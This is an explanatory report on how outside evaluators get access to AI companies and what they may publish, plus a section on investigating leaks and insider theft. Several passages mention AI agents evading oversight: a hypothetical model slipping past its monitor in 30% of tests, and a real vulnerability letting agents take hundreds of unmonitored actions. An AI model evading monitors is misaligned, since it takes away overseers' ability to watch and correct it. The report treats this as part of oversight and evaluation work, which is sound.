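Anthropic and OpenAI have opposite defaults for conversations with outside evaluators. Anthropic's employees may talk to METR unless the subject is off limits, while Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI says assessors can also ask it for official statements about things they learn informally.

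### The promise of "employee-like access"

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell far short of this. Von Arx noted that none of the evaluators could read Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

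The three dismissed researchers also regarded the agreements as a retreat. Korbak called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment, and wrote that nobody had a good answer. Both men had been in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

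Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The reply is compatible with the criticism, because an assessor can study one training run in depth and still know far less about the company than an employee who reads its Slack every day.

The phrase "employee-like" is also vague. OpenAI's employees do not see everything, so a company could claim to treat an evaluator like an employee while giving them only the access of someone in an unrelated department. In October, METR suggested a better comparison: evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

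OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. The industry has indeed not agreed on a standard, but there were proposals to start from. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The framework, published in January 2026 with 47 coauthors, defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. OpenAI also knew of METR's proposal, since its own footnote compares the two. So the lack of a standard explains the differences between companies' terms better than it explains why OpenAI chose narrower ones.

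OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro. Under that voluntary accord, the company had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The November programme may well satisfy that commitment. As thezvi noted, OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

A company can reasonably start with small pilots. Giving four organisations full access would create many new ways for information to leak, and some evaluators also work with rivals. Short projects let the company find out which restrictions get in the way before it signs a longer agreement. thezvi, who argued that OpenAI had not kept the promise, still welcomed the investigations as worthwhile and the assessors as good choices. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety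 practices and commitments. OpenAI could have piloted that too, for example by letting one evaluator trace a single release decision from the first test result to the final approval.

Some critics reject trade secrets as a reason to limit evaluators' access. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about intellectual property. But inspectors in those industries often have legal powers and established rules, while AI evaluators have had to negotiate their access with each company.

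### How evaluators protect what they receive

Companies are more likely to share secrets with an evaluator that can keep them. METR's February 2026 account of its practices shows how much work it takes to keep those secrets.

When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers directly involved may know the model's abilities, the timetable for testing and the developer's identity. They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to, and they say "playful-panda lab" instead of the company's name. That way, a stranger who overhears them learns little, and they don't have to decide each time whether it is safe to use the real name.

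METR's AI agents are public, and its core staff can read the code it uses to analyse results. For each evaluation of an unreleased model, METR also makes a secret copy of this code that only the people on that evaluation can open. Otherwise, a colleague might notice a change to the shared code and work out something about the new model.

At METR, only researchers working on an evaluation can send prompts to the model or see its outputs. METR's software checks each request for authorisation, and a separate control stops researchers from viewing transcripts of models they have no permission to study. An attacker who takes over one employee's account should therefore reach only that employee's projects. However, a colleague who could explain a strange output may never see it, which is also a drawback of compartments inside AI companies.

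METR also trains new staff for ordinary conversation. In one-on-one sessions, a colleague asks them awkward questions about secret work so that they can practise their answers. METR warns them that the title of a calendar entry may appear on a screen outside the meeting room, and that some rooms have poor soundproofing. It logs slips and near misses and reviews each one.

METR's policy restricts the opinions staff can share publicly, as well as the facts. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should avoid saying that no company is close to a certain capability, because listeners could take this as a hint about unreleased models. Researchers who know the industry unusually well therefore have to stay out of some public debates where their knowledge would be useful.

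Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would mean little. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation to keep the questions hidden. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that with this method "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expected it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. The method suits tests with fixed questions better than an investigation like the Hugging Face inquiry, where people have to read the company's records and decide what to ask next.

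Much of the evidence that METR's protections work comes from METR itself. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. Outside experts regularly advise it, and it tests its defences at least once a year. On 31 August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

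## What outside evaluators are allowed to publish

An evaluator usually needs a company's agreement before it can publish the company's secrets. Their contract determines how much the company can remove from a report and whether readers learn that anything is missing. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing any confidential information without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

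### From draft to publication

Suppose an evaluator tests a model that a company uses only internally. The model evades the company's monitor in 30% of tests, and an engineer mentions over lunch that her team noticed the weakness in June. The evaluator puts both facts in its draft report.

The company normally reads the draft before publication and may correct mistakes or ask the evaluator to remove details. For example, it could argue that the 30% figure would encourage attackers, or that the model's existence is still secret. The evaluator can agree, offer vaguer wording such as "a substantial share of tests", or object. If they still disagree, the contract determines who has the final say. The evaluator may then be able to tell readers that it left something out, and whether the missing material affected its conclusions.

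A company with a veto can block the report entirely, while one with a redaction right can only remove information from it. If the contract lists the categories of information the company may remove, such as customers' names, the evaluator can refuse other requests. But if the company may redact anything non-public, the evaluator can refuse few redactions, because almost everything it learned inside the company is non-public. It could still publish its conclusions, but perhaps with no evidence to support them.

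### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. To keep secrets from reaching rivals, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

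Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October. The company told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its discussions accurately, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team a week later. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information, Infobae reported. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because the evaluator it chose could publicly criticize an unreasonable redaction.

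Anthropic's employees may not share customer data, legally privileged material or architectural details with METR at all. In the example, METR could probably publish the 30% figure unless it fell into one of the redaction categories. But if the model's architecture caused the evasion, METR might never find out, and its report would contain nothing about the cause for Anthropic to redact.

SecureBio, as a first-tier evaluator, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. Yet Anthropic's list of what evaluators need includes freedom to publish their observations without prior restriction, according to Infobae. Until SecureBio has that freedom, readers of a favourable review cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved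 a critical one.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are more detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and how detectable bad behaviour is. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, according to its announcement, quoted by thezvi.

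Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is fair because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. In the example, however, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm that the engineer's team noticed the weakness in June, and the request might reveal who had talked. Apollo could look for written proof instead, but it has no access to Slack, where it would probably be.

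thezvi reports that Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models with the public. Transluce could examine the model in the example and tell OpenAI, but not the public, about the 30% figure. This limit is serious because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

| Evaluator and work | What the company controls | What the evaluator may publish or disclose |
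|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Review and approval of the text | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
| METR's embedded team (Anthropic) | Redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Its findings, and whether it thinks redactions were justified |
| SecureBio (Anthropic) | Approval before publication | What Anthropic approves; Anthropic may widen its rights later |
| Apollo (OpenAI) | Redaction of confidential information; attestation of what staff say | Unfavourable findings, the effect of redactions and refusals to attest |
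| Transluce (OpenAI) | No public results on internal-only models | Its assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests, within that limit |

The dismissed OpenAI researchers objected that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Apollo's right to disclose refusals and redactions partly addresses this objection, which applies more strongly to the restriction on Transluce.

### METR's report on research at Anthropic

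The best-documented case of heavy redaction comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better ones could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone had prepared for.

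The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and saw a significant risk that progress would speed up further.

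METR could publish these top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

These redactions did not fall under the October terms. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work had begun "well before" the embedded programme and was separate from it. The redactions are therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke its October promise. Still,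 Anthropic published the narrower October terms three weeks before the assessment came out and could have applied them.

Those terms might not have made much difference. If one of Anthropic's predefined categories covers training methods, much of the same evidence could be removed under the October terms.

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The summary below combines METR's published findings with descriptions of the redactions from McCandlish's post, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

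| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Benchmark scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Causes | AI probably accounts for a majority of it; faster growth in training compute does not explain it | What exactly is driving the speedup |
| Obstacles to further progress | METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |
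| Data that METR examined | A summary list, including staff numbers, code output, internal surveys and about 15 interviews | The detailed description |

Anthropic did not remove everything sensitive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was able to report that three unreleased models had finished training between July and October, though it used codenames that differ from Anthropic's internal ones. Even this timing could interest a competitor.

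A reader with only the published evidence cannot get very close to METR's answer. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and that METR thought most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This could mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

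Other published evidence is weaker still. In informal Slack polls, the average answer from Anthropic's staff was that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An engineer may well write code 12 times faster but still has to wait for a training run to finish before knowing whether the idea worked. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It relied partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see when it chose a figure near two over one near 1.3.

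### Two reports with different redactions

METR's Frontier Risk Report for February to March 2026, on AI agents inside four companies, begins with a notice that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where indicated.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, not for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

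The companies' redaction rights were as broad as Anthropic's in the November assessment, since each could remove any non-public information about itself. The difference in outcome probably has more to do with the subject. In the earlier report, METR asked whether AI agents could start running without permission, and a rival gains little from learning how well another company monitors its agents. In November, METR asked what was making Anthropic's research faster, which a rival would want to know.

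The reassuring notice also has weaknesses. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was subjective. The companies removed a number of interesting details that METR did not mention individually. Any company could also have left the exercise without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after seeing its private report.

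METR and Redwood Research had less freedom when they reported on OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026. According to Reuters, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected greater transparency in the future.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep some details secret at first. The evaluators had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. But OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, which weakens that reason. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so publication could also have helped other researchers check them.

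The ban on disclosing redactions may do more damage than the redactions themselves. When an evaluator is free to report important redactions and mentions none, readers can reasonably assume there were none. The terms of the OpenAI exercise ruled out such disclosure, so readers could not tell whether a summary was complete or its most serious finding had been removed.

### The case for trusting redacted conclusions

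Anthropic mainly argues that the evidence in the November report is itself dangerous. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk METR was warning about. The argument is persuasive for a training method that a rival could copy, but much weaker for evidence such as staff survey results, which would give a rival little help. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell how many it would have made for safety alone.

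Companies may also share more if they know they can control what becomes public. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if that was the only way to get the report. METR received most of the information it requested, although Anthropic withheld some that it considered too sensitive. If Anthropic had been required to publish everything METR saw, it would presumably have shown METR less, which would have made METR's conclusion easier to check but more likely to be wrong.

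A conclusion can be informative even without its evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. If METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when it had happened and 20% of the time when it had not, such a report should raise the reader's estimate to 80%. If the evidence is so ambiguous that METR would mistakenly report a doubling 40% of the time when none had happened, the estimate should rise only to 67%. How much the reader learns depends on METR's reliability, which is difficult to judge without seeing the evidence.

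In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published this finding even though Anthropic had given it non-public material for the review. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, and it says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could financially withstand losing one company's cooperation.

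The November conclusion is weaker evidence of METR's independence. Although it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

### The objections

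In its summary of the redactions, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the summary in German. METR also acknowledged that its report did not achieve transparency about evidence, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

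The objection to secrecy is stronger when the hidden evidence is ambiguous, because other experts who might weigh it differently cannot see it. If the evidence were a single clear measurement, a careful evaluator could report it correctly and little would be lost. METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

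thezvi read the redactions as a hint that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the published one. That is possible, since METR found the missing evidence especially informative. But evidence can be informative and still point in several directions, as METR said much of this did. Readers who fill a gap with their own expectations may end up more confident than the people who saw what was there.

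A company could also use its redaction right to mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives some reason for concern. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

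The difference is numerically small but could matter for policy. After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. The episode supports the case for outside review, since readers learned about the discrepancy only because METR had seen the private version and could publish the figure.

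Evaluators have their own reasons for restraint. In discussing its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with companies and had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may come to regard more and more unflattering claims as weak, without deciding to protect the company.

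In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything, or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its access has grown a lot since then, but its power to compel publication has not grown, because every right described here comes from an agreement that a company chose to sign.

### Proposed remedies

METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. It asked developers for timely publication and for openness about redactions and limits on access. According to NDTV, METR then promised that its report from inside Anthropic would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

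The November report followed part of this approach. Its redaction notice comes before any findings, and METR described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or where it appeared in the text. This helps readers see which conclusions they can check and which they have to take on trust.

If an evaluator receives both the full and public versions of a document, as Anthropic arranged for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it can also judge the redactions and report whether both versions leave a reader with the same impression. For the August 2026 statement about a factor of two, the impressions would not have been quite the same.

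Different funding would address an evaluator's reasons to hold back. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Funding alone would not be enough, because METR takes no money from Anthropic and still needs the company's permission to enter the building.

The more direct remedy is to let other people see the evidence without publishing it. A second evaluator could read METR's 100-page report under the same duty of secrecy and state whether it agreed. If the two reached different conclusions, the public would learn how much depended on judgement, without any training methods being revealed to rivals. Anthropic would have to consent to this. thezvi, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, proposed that Congress subpoena the company for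 the full report, which would not require its consent. Lawmakers would then have to keep the evidence secret, and they would need technical advisers to interpret it.

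## How violations are detected and investigated

When confidential information seems to have left a company, investigators look for people who could have taken it, question them, examine their devices and decide what happened. AI companies rarely describe this work unless a case reaches court. Two of the most detailed public accounts concern Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, and Xuechen Li, an engineer sued in 2025 by xAI, which makes the Grok models.

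### The first signal

Many investigations start with a computer log. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding, Google logged file transfers to outside storage services. It also collected badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication records in a database, which software and analysts checked for malicious activity. If someone's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the security team received an "Impossible Location Signal".

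Prosecutors alleged that Ding still uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He pasted material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when he sent more files from China to a second personal account.

xAI noticed sooner, but still too late to stop the copying. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which gives only the company's side, Li copied files to personal storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later. On his last day, 1 August, he certified in writing that he had returned everything. A routine review of security logs revealed the copying on 11 August.

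A log can show that an account moved a file at a certain time, but not what the person meant to do with it or what they told someone in conversation.

A press story proves that information got out, but investigators may learn little from it about the source. The reporter may have combined remarks from several people, none of whom disclosed much.

### From a signal to suspects

Investigators of a leak to the press usually have to begin with everyone who had access to the information, whereas a suspicious upload has an obvious suspect in the account's owner. Suppose that 40 employees opened the document a story describes, and that there is an 80% chance the source is among them. Without other evidence, each has a 2% chance of being the source. If eight of the 40 know the reporter, and investigators assume that any source among the 40 must be one of those eight, the chance for each of the eight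 rises to only 10%.

The details of a news story can help more. If the story repeats an error that appeared only in an early draft, that points to the people who read that draft. But investigators can easily be misled if they forget people who heard about the document in a meeting and never opened it.

Records tied to one person can also be wrong. Google's badge records placed Ding at his US office on three days in December 2023 when he was in China. Surveillance footage showed a colleague scanning his badge, and the colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this.

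### Interviews and devices

An interview lets an employee explain activity that looks suspicious. On 8 December 2023, Ding told a Google investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed an affidavit saying that he had permanently deleted all copies. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his positions at two Chinese start-ups.

Google could have disproved his statement that day from its own logs. But the company searched his older network activity only after 29 December, when it learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of one of the start-ups. He had already resigned by then. Less than two weeks before resigning, he had downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.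 The download therefore came after the affidavit.

Investigators should therefore check an employee's explanation against the full record before accepting it, at least when the material is very sensitive. Doing this for every employee who triggers an alert would take a lot of time and expose many innocent people's activity.

xAI obtained more from its interviews. It sent Li a demand letter on the day it found the copying, and met him twice that week with his criminal defence lawyer present. According to the complaint, Li admitted in person and in a handwritten statement that he had taken files and tried to hide it by deleting logs, renaming files and compressing them. An admission like this is strong evidence, but xAI still needed his devices and accounts to find out what he had taken and whether anyone else had received it.

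Li agreed to let an outside expert copy them. xAI then found that the password for the most important account was missing. Li had changed it on the day of the demand letter, and his lawyers said he could not remember the new one. Early notice can give a suspect time to block an investigation.

What an employee tells a company may also matter in a criminal case. At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer warned that parts of a proposed restraining order could infringe his right not to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The court issued the order the same day.

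### Findings and sanctions

Investigators usually find it harder to prove why someone took information than that they took it. In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August for insufficient evidence and left the trade secret convictions in place.

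Timing mattered to that decision. Chhabria's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was taking the files. Several of the indictment's examples of intent to help China, including his application to a government talent programme, date from late 2023.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

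Proving that an employee violated confidentiality does not prove that his next employer knew about it. Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, and xAI sued OpenAI separately, alleging that it stole trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Lin regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

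A company doesn't need this much proof to dismiss someone, because most US employers can dismiss staff without proving misconduct in court. It can also choose a milder response, such as a warning, more training or reduced access.

The company then has to decide what to tell everyone else. When OpenAI dismissed an employee for trading on inside information, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that the person had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not publish the employee's name or details of the trades. Staff could learn what kind of conduct broke the rules, while the employee kept some privacy. A vaguer reason, such as "mishandling information", might frighten staff without making clear what to avoid.

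### Four kinds of violation

Accidental violations can do more harm than deliberate ones. For example, an engineer who makes a careless mistake can expose more information than a colleague who deliberately tells a reporter about a product.

| Kind | Usual intent | Main harm | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft for a rival or a state | Money, a new job or loyalty to another organisation | Others acquire designs that cost a lot to develop | Ding at Google, convicted of trade-secret theft; Li at xAI, accused in a civil suit |
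| Trading on inside information | Personal profit | Other traders lose money, and prices may reveal the company's plans | An unnamed OpenAI employee, dismissed |
| Leaks to the press | Public interest, a grievance or a wish to impress | Ranges from a spoiled product launch to the exposure of a technical secret | About 20 Meta employees, dismissed |
| Careless handling | None | Depends on who finds the information | An xAI employee who published a working key |

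Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, records trades on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so anyone can spot a suspicious bet but needs other evidence to connect it to a person. According to Wired's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023, in 60 wallets (trading accounts). In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

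The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that 13 employees were trading. One person can open several wallets, and an employee can tip off a friend. Some traders may have inferred the launch from public clues or copied earlier bets.

Federal authorities have charged a Google information security engineer in a similar case. They accuse him of making more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for on Google, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). People who protect confidential information may also be able to misuse it.

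Meta dismissed about 20 employees in early 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company. It told The Verge that it expected to dismiss more, and that its policies forbid leaks whatever the intent. A rule like this is simple to apply, but it puts an employee who describes an unreleased gadget in the same category as one who warns the public of a danger. Investigators can ignore motive when deciding whether someone broke the rule and still consider it when recommending a sanction.

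In one case of carelessness, an xAI employee left a private key in code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that for about two months the key could have let anyone query xAI's private models. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, had alerted the employee in March, but the key still worked when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team at the end of April. For mistakes like this, fixing the leak quickly matters more than punishing the employee. Employees who expect to be fired for a slip have a reason to hide it, which may leave the information exposed for longer.

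### Insider-risk teams

Some companies have specialist staff who look for all four kinds. OpenAI has had an insider-risk team since at least 2025, and Google has analysts who review its database of access records. xAI's complaint mentions a dedicated information security team and software designed to detect and prevent the removal of data. None of these descriptions includes how many alerts the staff receive or how many turn out to be real.

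In 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had laid off some members of its insider-risk team (relayed in Zafar, *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*). OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. It may have replaced the staff with people who had different skills, or given the work to another team. The Financial Times reported the same year that OpenAI had compartmentalized information more tightly and made its vetting stricter, so the layoffs are only weak evidence that the company was relaxing its security.

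### Why most alerts may be false

An insider-risk team has to choose how suspicious something must look before it investigates. In a hypothetical example, a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom leak. Its software flags 90% of the leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Leakers | Other employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 50 | 54.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 4,945 | 4,945.5 |
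| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

Only 4.5 of the 54.5 flagged employees, or about 8%, are leakers. The software correctly clears 99% of innocent employees, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the flagged leakers by about 11 to one. A manager who hears that the software is "99% accurate" may assume that a flagged employee is almost certainly guilty, when there is about a 92% chance that the employee is innocent.

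Repeating the test increases the chance that an innocent employee will be flagged. If the company runs it every month and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag within a year is 11%.

A second check can help a lot. Suppose an analyst reviews each flag, keeps 90% of the leakers on the list and clears 95% of the others. About four leakers and 2.5 innocent employees would remain, so about 62% of those still under suspicion would be leakers. This works only if the analyst has new evidence, because looking at the same upload and finding it suspicious for the same reason adds very little.

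Software that looks for leaks will raise far more false alarms about some employees than others. Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators are one example, because their job involves regularly sending files to other organisations and opening documents from many projects. They may also know people who talk to journalists, which can look suspicious too.

Suppose 100 of the 5,000 employees have such jobs and the software wrongly flags 20% of them. If they are as likely to leak as anyone else, it will flag about 20 of them, and the chance that any one of those 20 is a leaker is less than 0.5%. If they were ten times as likely to leak, the chance would still be only about 4%, half the figure for flagged employees in general. Investigators should therefore give less weight to a flag on someone in this group, although they might well see a history of outside contacts as an extra reason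 for suspicion.

The company can reduce these errors by comparing such employees with colleagues who do similar work. It can also record which outside contacts it has approved, so that an analyst needs only minutes to dismiss an alert about an authorised message. Approved channels can also help the employee, because their records may prove that a message contained nothing secret, proof that is lost if the employee uses a personal app with disappearing messages.

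### Personal phones

A company can usually examine its own devices but has much less power over its employees' property. Google's security staff collected Ding's work laptop and work mobile device from his home. The FBI obtained warrants to seize electronic devices there and search his personal accounts, where agents found more than 1,000 confidential files.

A private company cannot get a search warrant. It can ask for consent, or it can sue and ask a judge to order access, as xAI did in the Li case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also allowed xAI to seek evidence faster than usual.

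An employee may have consented in a contract signed long before the investigation. xAI's standard agreement requires departing staff to give reasonable access to personal systems that held company information, so that the company can verify that the information was deleted. The later agreement with Li was much broader, covering everything on the listed devices and accounts. It treated any message about AI as relevant, even one that contained nothing confidential, so investigators could read, for example, an engineer's message to a friend about a rival's published paper.

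California's Labor Code generally bars employers from requiring staff to reveal their personal accounts and messages, but it still lets employers request material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI made such a request in 2026, when it asked three safety researchers to show their Signal chats. An employee may agree only for fear of losing their job, and the friends, doctors and lawyers whose messages are on the employee's phone have not agreed.

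Searching an employee's phone can produce strong evidence of a violation, such as a confidential file or a message offering one to a reporter. If the search finds neither, handing over the phone does little to clear the employee, who may have deleted the messages or used another device.

The company could narrow its request by having an outside examiner search only for messages with a named person between two dates, and pass on only those that contain company information. This would protect most private conversations, though it might miss a leak that used a code word or went through someone else.

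### Fair procedures

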